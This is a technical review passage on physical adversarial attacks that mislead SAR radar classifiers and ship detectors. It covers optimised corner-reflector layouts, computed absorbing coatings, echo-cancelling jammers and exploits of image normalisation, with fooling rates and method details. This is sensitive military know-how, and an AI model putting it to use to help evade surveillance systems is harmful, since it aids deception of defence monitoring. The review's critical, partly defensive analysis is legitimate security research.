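A real reflector stays where the attacker puts it, but the radar may view it from any direction. Earlier attacks assumed a known aspect angle and pointed every reflector exactly at the radar. Lemeire and colleagues drop that assumption in SAIPAS (Simulated Aspect-angle-Invariant Physical Adversarial SAR attack), which searches for one fixed arrangement of reflectors that misleads the classifier from as many directions as possible. They first posted the work in November 2025 under the name SAAIPAA, and by October 2026 had revised the experiments to use dimmer reflectors.

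### A reflector that covers a quarter of the compass

SAIPAS uses trihedrals, which are three metal plates that meet like the inside corner of a box. A wave that enters the corner bounces off all three plates, and each bounce reverses one component of its direction, so the wave leaves the way it came. This works for any radar facing into the corner, so a trihedral gives a strong echo over about 90° of azimuth. The long scatterers that worked best in SMGAA lose their echo when the viewing angle changes by about a degree.

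Four trihedrals facing four directions therefore cover all 360° of azimuth. SAIPAS spaces the directions evenly, and the attacker chooses each reflector's position and tilt, plus one rotation for the whole set. This gives $3m+1$ parameters for $m$ reflectors, or 13 for four.

### One layout, many views

Write $S$ for the vehicle and its surroundings, $R(\Theta)$ for the reflectors laid out according to the numbers $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{O}(\cdot,\theta,\phi)$ for the image that the radar forms from incidence angle $\theta$ and azimuth $\phi$. The attacker picks $N$ viewing angles and solves

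$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\Big(f\big(\mathcal{O}(S,\theta_n,\phi_n)+\mathcal{O}(R(\Theta),\theta_n,\phi_n)\big),\,y\Big)$$

The same $\Theta$ appears in every term, so a layout that fools the network only from the north scores poorly. The average loss also rises when the network becomes more confident in an error it was already making, so it does not exactly match the fooling rate.

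The first image in the sum is a real MSTAR recording. The second is a simulation, which SAIPAS computes as follows:

1. It moves the radar along a straight track and works out the distance $r$ to each reflector at every pulse.
2. It treats the echo as a delayed and weakened copy of the transmitted chirp, $E^r(t) = (A^r/A^t)\,E^t(t-2r/c)$, where $A^t$ and $A^r$ are the amplitudes of the pulse and the echo.
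3. It derives $A^r$ from the shape of the reflector. A wave can return from a trihedral along 15 paths: three with a single bounce, six with two bounces and six with three. SAIPAS traces the early bounces as if the plates were mirrors, computes the field that the last plate sends back, and adds the paths together.
4. It sums the echoes of all the reflectors, removes the carrier and focuses the result into an image.

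The method used in step 3 dates from 1995, and its predictions agreed well with measurements of real trihedrals. Steps 1 and 4 provide the imaging process that Ruan and colleagues found missing from earlier attacks. SAIPAS is also more restricted than SMGAA, because it can add only the radar return that a metal corner of a given size would produce.

The layout also has to stay fixed relative to the vehicle in every chip, but MSTAR centres its vehicles only roughly. The team turned all images of a class to a common heading, averaged them, and fitted a rectangle to the whole outline visible in the average. In each chip, they then moved the rectangle until the bright pixels lay along its radar-facing edge, and measured the reflectors' positions from the rectangle.

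### The genetic search

A reflector drops out of view when the radar passes the edge of its 90° sector, so the loss can jump when the attacker turns the set slightly. Lemeire and colleagues therefore chose search methods that need no gradient. The one that won, a genetic search, keeps a population of layouts and breeds better ones from it:

1. It creates 40 random layouts.
2. It renders each layout at all the chosen viewing angles, runs the classifier on the resulting images and records the average loss.
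3. It draws three layouts at random and makes the one with the highest loss a parent. It repeats such draws until it has enough parents.
4. It mixes the numbers of two parents to produce children that mostly resemble one or the other.
5. It changes some of the children's numbers at random, which lets the search reach layouts that no parent resembled.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new generation, for 60 rounds.

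These settings come from the first version of the paper, which called the method differential evolution, although its draws and mixing are those of a genetic algorithm. At 40 layouts a round, the search tries about 2,400 layouts for each vehicle. The team simulated each layout at viewing angles about 10° apart, so a vehicle recorded at two incidence angles needs roughly 170,000 chips.

In that version, the genetic search reached a fooling rate of 60.8%. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves candidate layouts towards the best ones found so far, reached 58.7%, and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of the loss, reached 52.1%. Nine settings of the genetic search gave rates between 59.1% and 65.8% in no obvious order, so differences of a few points between SAIPAS results may be due to chance in the search.

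The search uses only the loss, which the attacker can compute from the classifier's output scores. The main test counts as white-box because the attacker can run the victim network as often as he likes, but he never needs its weights. None of the victim networks had a defence in front of it, but an attacker could include one in $f$ and run the same search.

### Fooling rates

The team mainly attacked AConvNet. They searched for a separate reflector layout for each of the ten MSTAR classes, then tested each layout on images spaced about 2.5° apart in azimuth. An attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to any wrong class. The table gives the fooling rate averaged over the classes.

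| Reflectors | What the attacker does | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Searches for a layout | 69.1% |
| 3 | Searches for a layout | 40.7% |
| 8 | Searches for a layout | 82.2% |
| 4 | Places them at random | 7.4% |
| 4 | Searches with images 90° apart instead of 10° | 37.0% |
| 1 | Knows the angle exactly | 99.2% |
| 1 | Knows the angle to within 45° | 47.3% |

AConvNet classified more than 99% of clean chips correctly, so it would still classify about 30% correctly with four reflectors around the vehicle.

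Three reflectors cover only 270° around the vehicle. If they worked as well as four wherever one was visible to the radar, the fooling rate would be three quarters of 69.1%, or about 52%. The actual rate is 11 points lower, so the gaps in coverage explain only part of the drop from four reflectors to three. Using eight reflectors instead of four makes two visible from every direction and raises the fooling rate by 13 points, but it also doubles the number of conspicuous metal objects around the vehicle.

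The drop from 69.1% to 37.0% shows how much the attack depends on having images from many sides. At 90° spacing, the search uses about one image per reflector for each incidence angle, and the result may not hold across the rest of the sector. At 10° spacing, in the first version, the layout for one vehicle fooled the network on 72.9% of the images used in the search and 71.0% of the others. Lemeire and colleagues explain that a few degrees of azimuth change a SAR image much as a small rotation would. Designers train classifiers to ignore small rotations, so an error at one angle tends to persist at the next.

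The best comparison for what the attacker loses by not knowing the angle is between 99.2% and 69.1%, because the radar sees one reflector at a time in both cases. The 30-point gap probably overstates the loss somewhat, since the team measured the 99.2% on the same image it had used to compute the reflector's position. The 47.3% is a poor guide to the value of partial knowledge, because the attacker in that test optimised the position on a single image, and an attacker who knows more should not do worse than one who knows nothing.

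The 99.2% is also hard to reconcile with the SMGAA results. In Peng and colleagues' tests, single compact scatterers such as trihedrals fooled the networks only about 22% of the time. Their search was smaller, but the gap is very large, and brightness may explain some of it. Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their rates with those of earlier attacks because, they say, each attack limits its reflectors differently and an unrealistic attack can easily achieve a high rate.

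### What random placement rules out

Any bright object near a vehicle changes the chip, so a high fooling rate might mean only that the network misclassifies vehicles near any bright object. To test this, the team gave four reflectors random positions and tilts but kept them 90° apart in azimuth. The fooling rate fell from 69.1% to 7.4%.

This result makes two simple explanations unlikely. A reflector bright enough to dim the rest of the chip during rescaling would do so almost anywhere, so random layouts should have worked nearly as well as the optimised ones. They should also have worked nearly as well if reflectors succeeded merely by covering some of the ground, which MSTAR networks partly use to identify a vehicle. The control doesn't rule out that a search could find the patch of ground a network relies on most.

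The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the search, because many randomly tilted reflectors are nearly invisible to the radar. The permitted tilts range from facing straight up to facing the horizon. By the paper's reflection formula, a trihedral pointing within about 40° of the vertical returns almost nothing to a radar at MSTAR's usual shallow angles. If the team sampled the tilts uniformly, this affected about four in ten random reflectors, and counting only the images with a visible reflector would raise the 7.4% to roughly 13%.

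Random placement also wastes reflectors, because most of a chip is open ground, where SMGAA's scatterers were least effective too. A fairer control would keep the optimised tilts and place the reflectors randomly on the vehicle or right beside it. The result would probably be well above 13%, but it is unlikely to be close to 69.1%.

An experiment in the first version gives some idea of how much position alone matters. The fooling rate was 56.8% when the search could choose only the positions, with all the angles fixed at sensible values, and 65.8% when it could choose everything.

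### Attacking a network the attacker does not have

Lemeire and colleagues also searched for layouts on one network and tested them on others. Layouts computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. That can happen when the second network is easier to mislead. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool in the first version, whether the layouts were computed on it or on other networks. DenseNet-121 and ResNet50 were easy to fool, with white-box rates above 80%.

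SMGAA transferred much worse, with an average fooling rate of 25.7% on other networks. SAIPAS may transfer better because each layout has to work from dozens of directions. A quirk of one network at one angle adds little to the average loss, so the search favours weaknesses that persist across views, which other networks may be more likely to share. Brighter reflectors would also help. The paper does not test either explanation.

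The same team trained all five networks in the same way on MSTAR, whereas a real attacker would have to train a substitute network on other images, perhaps of other vehicles. The transfer results show that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, but they are little evidence that the attack would work without the victim's training data.

### How much the simulation assumes

MSTAR stores its images on a relative scale, so the team had to choose how bright a 30 cm trihedral should look beside a tank. In the first version, a reflector seen head-on was as bright as the average of the vehicles' brightest pixels, each taken at the vehicle's brightest angle. The revised version halves that brightness. Since a vehicle can look much dimmer from other angles, the dimmer reflector may still be brighter than the vehicle from many directions.

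Comparing the two versions gives a rough check on this choice. At half the brightness, the success rate was 40.7% instead of 51.6% with three reflectors, 69.1% instead of 65.8% with four, and 82.2% instead of 88.3% with eight. Other parts of the experiment may also have changed, so these differences can't be attributed to brightness alone, but the attack still works without the original setting. An attacker could also correct an error in brightness by resizing the reflectors. The amplitude of a trihedral's echo grows with the square of its side, so making the sides about 40% longer doubles the amplitude.

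Adding the two images is a more serious simplification. Like the two earlier attacks, it leaves out waves that bounce between the hull and a reflector. It also leaves out blocking. If the search puts a north-facing reflector just south of the vehicle, the vehicle would block it from a radar to the north, but the simulation draws the reflector anyway. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and say that leaving out blocking may overstate the range of angles over which the attack works. They describe another attack, SAR-PAA by Ma and colleagues, that computes the echo of the vehicle and the surrounding scatterers from an electromagnetic model. SAR-PAA requires a detailed model of the vehicle, which SAIPAS doesn't need because it uses recorded images.

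The layout doesn't specify height either, as it gives only two ground coordinates for each position. A raised object appears shifted towards the radar in a SAR image because it is closer to an airborne radar than the ground directly below it. At a depression angle of 15°, a reflector on a roof 2.4 m up would appear about 0.6 m, or two resolution cells, too close to the radar. Placing the reflectors on the ground would remove this shift, but no single correction to the layout would, because the direction of the shift changes as the radar moves round the vehicle.

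The attacker is assumed not to know the viewing angle, but the test mainly varies the azimuth. The team had images of all ten classes at depression angles of 15° and 17°, but only three classes also had images at 30° and 45°. Satellites usually look down more steeply than 17°, so for most of the vehicles the results do not show whether a layout would work at those angles.

The attack still assumes that the attacker knows a lot. He needs the radar's specifications to predict how a reflector will look, and even the team had to estimate some of MSTAR's, such as the pulse length and the platform's speed, from similar radars. He also needs clean images of the same vehicle on the same ground, taken by the same radar from all sides. An army could photograph its own tank with its own radar, but the images would differ from the enemy's, and the earlier tests with simulated images suggest that this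 mismatch can substantially weaken the attack.

The classifier was trained on many of those clean images, because the team used 70% of the images for training and didn't exclude them when choosing images to attack. This probably doesn't inflate the fooling rate, since networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on and so are harder to fool with them. But each MSTAR class appears in a single scene, so the experiment never tests a vehicle in a new place, and the effect of a reflector layout on other ground remains unknown.

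The attack also has practical limits. The simulation assumes that the attacker positions every reflector exactly, and the search may put one where it blocks a hatch or an optical sensor. If the vehicle moves, the attacker must lay out the ground reflectors again, so the attack suits a parked vehicle much better than a moving one.

### No test on a flying radar

The revised paper still describes SAIPAS as validated only in simulation, like every other attack of this kind that Lemeire and colleagues know of. No later field test appears in the research literature up to October 2026. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) similarly describes existing attacks on SAR detectors as largely confined to the digital domain.

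Radar engineers routinely put out trihedrals to calibrate SAR systems, so the reflectors for a physical test should be easy to supply. The harder requirements are a radar flight over a suitable vehicle, or several flights to cover different azimuths, and a classifier trained on images from that radar. The test would include effects that the simulation omits, such as deviations from the planned flight path, rough plates, and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull.

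In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues designed, built and measured a jamming device more complicated than a corner reflector: a panel that changes the phase of reflected waves in real time. Some simulated attacks on classifiers rely on panels of this type. The measurements are evidence that an attacker could make one, but jamming a radar image is a different task from making a classifier give a wrong answer, which also depends on how the network responds to the altered image.

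## Changing or weakening the target's own echo

Reflectors on the ground are conspicuous and stay behind when the vehicle drives off. An attacker can avoid both problems by changing the vehicle's own echo. A coating could absorb part of the radar signal, or a transmitter could cancel part of the echo. The methods in this section compute what such a coating or signal should do to the image, but their designers have not built the coating or the transmitter.

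### From surface coefficients to a wrong label

*SAR-AE-SFP* (the last three letters stand for scattering feature parameters) starts from a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, whose surface consists of many thousands of small triangles. RaySAR, an open-source simulator, follows rays from the radar to the model and back, including rays that bounce off several surfaces. It computes the strength of each reflection with two formulas from optics:

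$$I_s = F_s\,(\vec N\cdot\vec H)^{1/F_r} \qquad\qquad I_d = F_d\,I_0\,(\vec N\cdot\vec L)^{F_b}$$

The first gives the mirror-like part of the reflection, and the second gives the diffuse part, which spreads in all directions. $\vec N$ is the direction the triangle faces, $\vec L$ points to the radar, $\vec H$ lies halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays, and $I_0$ is the strength of the arriving signal. The other four symbols describe the surface. The attack changes the reflection coefficient $F_s$ and the scattering coefficient $F_d$, but not the roughness $F_r$ or the brightness factor $F_b$.

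It changes them by blending the vehicle's material with that of the ground:

$$F' = (1-w)\,F_{\text{vehicle}} + w\,F_{\text{ground}}$$

A triangle with $w=0$ keeps its own material, and one with $w=1$ reflects like the ground around it. If a panel has a coefficient of 0.8 and the ground 0.2, a weight of 0.5 gives the panel 0.5. Each triangle has separate weights for its two coefficients, and all of them start at random values between 0 and 1. The search then runs as follows:

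1. RaySAR renders the vehicle from 36 azimuths, 10° apart, at an elevation of 15°.
2. The classifier labels the images, and the attacker computes the average loss.
3. The attacker raises the weights of one twentieth of the triangles by 0.001, renders the images again and computes the new loss.
4. The change in loss divided by 0.001 serves as an estimate of the gradient, because the simulator can't supply one.
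5. An optimiser moves the weights of that group in the direction that raises the loss, and the attacker goes on to the next group.

A full search runs for 25 rounds, which takes at least 18,000 images per vehicle if every round covers all twenty groups. The shortcut in step 3 saves a lot of computation, but it uses one loss difference for a whole group, so it can't distinguish between the triangles within that group. Like the search in SAIPAS, the loop needs only the classifier's output scores and could include a defence, but the experiments used undefended networks.

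### The gain over image attacks

*SAR-AE-SFP* compares the method with two attacks on the image. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern of pixel changes to every chip, and a patch attack pastes a small patterned area into each chip. As a control, the researchers also changed the surface coefficients at random. The table gives the fooling rates on ResNet50 in percent, each based on 36 images.

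| Vehicle | Optimised coefficients | Random coefficients | Universal perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 97.2 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BTR-60 personnel carrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T-72 tank | 83.3 | 0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| ZIL-131 truck | 86.1 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 19.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

The random control suggests that the pattern of the surface changes matters, not just their presence. This evidence would be stronger if the paper stated how large the random changes were.

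For the T-72, the paper puts the gain over the image attacks at more than 30 points on convolutional networks and more than 13 on transformers, a newer type of network. These gains owe something to weak competition. The universal perturbation hardly worked at all here, which the paper attributes to networks that had fitted the simulated images too closely. It worked much better in a later test of the method, under the name SAR-SPA, that Ruan and colleagues report for seven vehicle classes. Averaging their results by type of network gives these fooling rates:

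| Networks | Surface coefficients | Universal perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional | 70.8% | 51.8% | 23.4% |
| Two transformers | 23.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |

Over all ten networks, the lead over the universal perturbation is just under 16 points, and *SAR-SPA* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same average gain. That is about half the lead originally claimed for convolutional networks, and on transformers the lead almost disappears. Neither comparison of SAR-SPA includes PGD or another attack that computes new pixel changes for every chip, so the results do not show that changing the surface is the strongest option for an attacker who can choose between the two methods.

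The later test also gave a different result for the BTR-60. The first paper suggests that its outline and texture are too distinctive for a network to confuse it with another vehicle, yet the later attack fooled ResNet50 on 83.9% of BTR-60 images. The rate for the ZIL-131 instead fell from 86.1% to 32.5%. Results for a single vehicle evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

An attack is more useful if one set of coefficients works from all sides. *SAR-AE-SFP* optimised the T-72's surface at 36 azimuths and tested it at 360. Averaged over ten networks, the fooling rate was 84.2% in the best 60° sector and 48.0% in the worst. The attacker therefore does not need to know the azimuth, though the elevation stayed at 15° throughout. Treating only part of the vehicle may also be enough, since the tank's front armour contributed most to the attack when the researchers changed one component at a time.

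All the training images came from RaySAR too. They covered each vehicle at steps of 1°, so the networks had an easy task and classified every clean test image correctly. A classifier trained on real recordings might rely on different features. A vehicle with a weakened echo also still blocks the beam, so its shadow remains. The experiment by Heiligers and Huizing showed that shadows alone can identify most MSTAR vehicles, so a defender can train a classifier on shadows, which a coating can't remove.

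### From the image back to the surface

Searching through the simulator is slow because each gradient estimate requires new images. In *SAR-PATT*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead work out how the image should change first, and then look for a surface that produces that change. *SAR-PATT* uses the same simulator as *SAR-AE-SFP* and shares several authors with it.

RaySAR's intermediate output is a list of scattering points, each with a position and an intensity. Turning this list into an image is a differentiable step, so the attacker can follow the classifier's gradient back to the individual points. He minimises

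$$c\,\|\sigma(\omega)-x\|_2^2 + H\big(y',\,f(G(\sigma(\omega)))\big)$$

Here $x$ holds the original intensities, $G$ forms the image, $f$ is the classifier, and $\omega$ holds the numbers the attacker adjusts. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every new intensity between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes. The second is small when the classifier outputs $y'$, the wrong class to which it assigns the highest probability. During the search, the method cancels changes below 0.0001, so the attacker has to alter fewer points.

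The attacker next maps these points onto the vehicle. The simulator has recorded where each ray hit the vehicle model, so they can assign every altered point to one of the model's triangles. If several points fall on one triangle, they use the one that changed most. They then try scattering coefficients between 0 and 1 to bring the simulated intensity as close as possible to the desired one.

Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated images of a car, a jeep and a van, which they added to ten classes of real MSTAR images. The table shows fooling rates averaged over six networks, before and after the mapping to the surface.

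| Vehicle | Triangles | Changed points | Changed surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 207,830 | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Jeep | 93,927 | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Van | 139,097 | 92.6% | 76.6% |

The 97.87% fooling rate in the abstract is for the car. The average for the three vehicles is 80.5%, about nine points below the rate before the mapping. Part of the loss occurs because a large triangle can take only one new coefficient, even if its points need different ones. The van has large triangles where the attack needs to act, and its fooling rate on one network, VGG-16, fell from 95.5% to 26.4%.

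These results are harder to interpret because every attacked vehicle was simulated and all the other classes were real. A network could have learned to recognise the three vehicles partly by how the simulated images look. That might make the vehicles easier or harder to disguise, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The attack transferred unevenly between networks. Surfaces computed on VGG-16 fooled the five other networks 76.8% of the time on average, while surfaces computed on those five fooled VGG-16 only 1.6% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could therefore succeed most of the time or almost never.

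The paper also claims that the attack is robust to viewing angle. Fooling rates on ResNet50 stayed within a few points as the radar's angle changed from 19° to 27°, with the vehicle turned through a full circle at each setting. But the results appear to come from new perturbations computed at each angle, and the paper leaves a single perturbation that works from several views to future work. The test therefore shows that an attacker can find a suitable surface for each view, but a coated vehicle would have to keep the same surface for all of them. *SAR-AE-SFP* comes closer to meeting that requirement.

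### Modulating the amplitude of a few points

*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparser attack, SAR-AMAE. It first separates the vehicle from the background with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best divides the pixels into two groups, and then tidies the outline. The attack can alter scattering centres only inside this area. It searches over their positions and amplitudes with differential evolution, which is closely related to the genetic search in SAIPAS. The radar's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest echoes it can record, limits the amplitudes.

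The average success rate over ten classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, was 35.81%. This is well below the rates for the two coating methods, but the attack changes only a few pixels. Confining so few changes to the target can also lower the success rate. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, a one-pixel attack fooled five networks 16.8% of the time on average, and 8.8% when combined with Otsu's method, presumably to confine the pixel to the target.

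SAR-AMAE also passes its changes through a simulated radar echo to check that they survive focusing, which is a more demanding test than adding them to a finished image. The method still treats a scattering centre's amplitude as a number that the attacker can set. On a real vehicle, the attacker would have to attach a stronger reflector to raise the amplitude, or cover or reshape whatever produces the bright spot to lower it.

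### What the coating would have to do

To build any of these attacks, an attacker would have to find materials that match the computed values. The two RaySAR formulas omit the radar's wavelength, its polarisation and the thickness of a coating, all of which affect how a real absorber works, so a manufacturer can't look up a paint with a scattering coefficient of 0.4. The attacker would first have to coat test plates, measure their echo at the victim's frequency from many angles, and fit the coefficients to the measurements. He would also need to know how rain, mud and wear change the coefficients.

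*SAR-AE-SFP* names no material. It says both coefficients should fall, so the surface has to absorb energy. Roughening the metal would not be enough, because that mainly turns mirror-like reflection into diffuse reflection. Luo and colleagues suggest carbon fibres, nanotubes or graphene where the echo should weaken, and corner reflectors where it should grow.

The size of the triangles makes the second suggestion hard to carry out. If the car in *SAR-PATT* has about 25 m² of surface, an average triangle covers little more than 1 cm². Such a triangle is narrower than the three-centimetre wavelength of an X-band radar, and a corner reflector of that size would not work. The fine detail is probably unnecessary, since one resolution cell of an MSTAR image would contain several hundred such triangles. A few larger panels with the right average echo might work as well, but no experiment in the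 paper tests this. Luo and colleagues list grouping the altered triangles as future work. Their attack works best on the vehicle with the most triangles, which would be the hardest to coat.

*SAR-PATT* also changes only the diffuse coefficient, on the grounds that objects usually reflect radar signals diffusely. This is truer of soil or grass than of a car. Reflection from sheet metal and smooth armour is mostly specular (mirror-like), so a real coating would have to change the specular reflection, which the method doesn't change.

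Roughness could matter more than either coefficient. When Ruan and colleagues added a corner reflector to a T-72, the attack succeeded 12.2% of the time. The success rate rose to 72.2% after they changed the reflector's scattering coefficient and to 85.6% after they changed its roughness. This result is for an added object, not a coating, but it suggests that an error in a material's roughness could cancel the effect of a computed coating, or that an attacker could exploit roughness directly.

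### Dimming ships to mislead a detector

The Adversarial Attenuation Patch, from *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), weakens the target's image directly. It attacks detectors rather than classifiers. A detector searches a whole scene and draws a box around each object it finds, so it can miss a ship or report one where there is only water. The results are not fooling rates and can't be compared with those above.

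An ordinary patch replaces part of the image, which leaves an obvious foreign object in a SAR scene. The attenuation patch subtracts a pattern from the pixels around the ship:

$$x_{adv} = x - \delta\odot M$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. An energy constraint ties the strength of the subtraction to the brightness of the ship. Let $E_x$ be the average original brightness of the pixels under the patch. The attacker chooses a fraction $\tau$ and shifts the whole pattern so that its average becomes $E_p = \tau E_x$, then limits every value to within two standard deviations of $E_p$ to remove extreme spots. If the area has an average brightness of 100 and $\tau$ is 0.3, the patch subtracts 30 on average. With a standard deviation of 10, every pixel loses between 10 and 50. The paper doesn't give its value of $\tau$, so readers can't tell from the results how much of a ship's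 echo the attacker has to suppress.

The attacker optimises the pattern over 3,000 gradient steps on the detector's loss. Each step randomly crops, rotates or brightens the image so the patch does not depend on one exact view.

The researchers tested the patch against the detector YOLOv5-M on 100 images from a public collection of ships. The detector's average precision, which reflects both missed ships and false alarms, fell from about 97% to 37.2%. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The best competing patch reduced average precision only to 64.0%. However, the researchers placed the competing patches at random and used the true ship positions to centre the new one on the ships. This is a reasonable attack because a shipowner knows where the ship is, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the new patch's advantage comes from attenuation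 and how much from placement.

The detector failed in three ways. Sometimes it found the ship but with much lower confidence, which matters if the system discards uncertain detections. It also reported ships that did not exist, and these false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. Finally, it missed some ships completely, and the share it missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%. Only a complete miss reliably hides a ship, and the detector still found more than half of them. False alarms could waste an analyst's time, but they could also draw attention to the area.

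Everything up to this point took place in finished images. For a physical version, the paper proposes a jammer, a transmitter whose signal reaches the radar together with the ship's echo:

$$x_{phy} = \mathcal{I}(s_r + s_j)$$

Here $s_r$ is the echo, $s_j$ is the jamming signal and $\mathcal{I}$ is the radar's image processing. The idea comes from barrage jamming, which covers a target with noise. Noise adds energy, but the patch has to remove it, so the jamming signal must arrive with the opposite phase to the echo to dim a pixel.

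This requires precise phase control. A jammer could try to halve a pixel's brightness by sending a signal half as strong as the echo, but if the phase is wrong by 60°, the pixel keeps 87% of its brightness, and beyond about 75° it becomes brighter than before. At a wavelength of three centimetres, 75° corresponds to an error of about 3 mm in the distance between the jammer and the reflecting part of the ship, measured along the radar's line of sight. The jammer would have to meet this tolerance for every bright part of the ship while the radar flies past and the ship rolls. An absorbing coating would not need phase control, but the attacker would again have to find a material with the right properties.

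A jammer can add a false pattern more easily than it can cancel an echo. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulate adding a pattern to fool classifiers. They combine the jamming signal with the vehicle's echo before focusing and use differential evolution to adjust the signal's energy, extent and phase pattern. The attack fooled six networks on MSTAR about 90% of the time on average, with the lowest rate, 71.3%, on a transformer. The simulation models the signal more fully than the attenuation patch does, but it assumes the victim radar's imaging parameters are known. A working jammer would have to measure the incoming pulses and respond in time.

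## Hiding a target by exploiting normalisation and detection thresholds

An attacker can make a target fainter in a radar image without touching it. The system rescales each chip before classification, and its detector compares each pixel with its surroundings, so both steps depend on other echoes. If the attacker adds a very strong echo nearby, a vehicle that reflects as much as before appears darker after rescaling or falls below the detection threshold.

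This attack would be much easier to set up than a computed coating or a jammer that cancels an echo. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the network. He needs one large piece of metal, whose exact position hardly matters, and a good guess about how the system scales its images.

### Five ways to rescale a chip

Min-max scaling maps the darkest pixel of a chip to 0 and the brightest to 1. For a pixel of amplitude $x$,

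$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The brightest pixel appears in the denominator of the normalisation, so a single new, brighter pixel can darken all the others. Many systems then multiply by 255 and round to store each value in 8 bits.

*Radar Classification of Contiguous Activities of Daily Living* (Guendel, 2019) applies a similar rule to an indoor radar that distinguishes sitting, walking and falling. Its range map plots echo strength against distance and time. Guendel converts the map to a logarithmic scale and divides each column, which is one moment in time, by its largest value. This keeps a person's trace from fading as they walk away, but it also makes the trace depend on other strong reflectors in the room.

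Logarithmic scaling compresses the bright end of the range. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, train classifiers on simulated SAR images and test them on real ones. The two kinds of image can differ in dynamic range even for the same vehicle and viewing conditions, so the team maps both with

$$x' = \frac{\log(1+cA)}{\log(1+c)}, \qquad c = 1000$$

where $A$ is the amplitude after min-max scaling. The logarithm comes second, so the brightest pixel still sets the scale.

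Standardisation subtracts the chip's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Each pixel contributes to $\sigma$ through its squared distance from the mean, so a very bright pixel affects $\sigma$ far more than an ordinary one.

Percentile clipping replaces the extremes with two values that most pixels lie between. If $P_1$ and $P_{99}$ are the chip's 1st and 99th percentiles,

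$$x' = \frac{\min(\max(x,P_1),P_{99}) - P_1}{P_{99}-P_1}$$

Anything brighter than $P_{99}$ becomes 1, however bright it was.

The last method takes its statistics only from the ground around the target. Camilo, Collins and Malof (2017), in *A large comparison of feature-based approaches for buried target classification*, use it on a vehicle-mounted radar that looks for buried objects such as landmines. They cut out a patch of 3 by 3 m around each suspicious spot and compute

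$$x' = \frac{x-\mu_{bg}}{\sigma_{bg}}$$

The background mean and deviation come from the pixels outside a central window of 1.5 by 1.5 m, so the target doesn't affect how it is scaled.

### One reflector, five results

The amplitudes in this example are invented. A 128 by 128 chip shows a vehicle whose brightest point has amplitude 1 and whose body has amplitude 0.2. The ground around it has a mean amplitude of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over the whole chip, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, and the darkest pixel is close to 0. A reflector away from the vehicle then adds a single pixel of amplitude 10.

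| Scaling | Ground | Body | Brightest point of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, 8 bits | 10 → 1 | 51 → 5 | 255 → 26 |
| Logarithmic | 0.54 → 0.23 | 0.77 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.67 |
| Standardisation | −0.2 → −0.1 | 3.0 → 1.6 | 19 → 10 |
| Background statistics, reflector outside the central window | 0 → 0 | 8.0 → 1.7 | 48 → 10 |
| Background statistics, reflector inside it | no change | no change | no change |

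Under min-max scaling, the reflector makes the rest of the scene ten times darker. Multiplying by ten would undo this if the system kept exact values, but rounding to 8 bits permanently destroys the detail. Parts of the body with amplitudes between 0.1 and 0.3 drop from about fifty grey levels to six, and the ground, including its speckle, drops to two or three.

The logarithmic mapping preserves most of the contrast between the target and the ground when a reflector is added. A logarithm turns division into subtraction, so the ground, body and bright point all drop by about 0.3, and the differences between them hardly change. The difference between body and ground is 0.23 without the reflector and 0.21 with it. Subtracting the chip's mean after taking the logarithm would remove most of the shift.

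Other compression curves fall in between. With a square root in place of the logarithm, the body would drop from 0.45 to 0.14. In *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps*, Hinderer, Riese and colleagues (2026) compared linear, logarithmic and power-law scales for a network that sharpens plots of distance against speed. The power law gave the best results overall. They add that radar researchers often use a linear scale without comparing it with a logarithmic one. They did not test attacks, so their results give no evidence on which scale is safest.

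Standardisation spreads the reflector's influence over 16,384 pixels, but the standard deviation still rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. A real echo covers several pixels, and if its energy equals that of three pixels at full brightness, the standard deviation reaches about 0.14 and the vehicle's contrast falls to just over a third of its original value.

Using background statistics makes the attack stronger if the reflector lies on the ground beside the target, because open ground has a small deviation, which one bright pixel increases almost fivefold in this example. A reflector on the vehicle does not change the scale. An attacker who knows the rule would therefore place the reflector outside the central window, whereas any position in the chip works against min-max scaling.

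Percentile clipping resists this attack best. One per cent of the chip is 164 pixels, so one new bright pixel moves $P_{99}$ by only one place in the ranking and barely changes how the vehicle looks. Clipping makes the reflector white, no brighter than the vehicle's own highlights.

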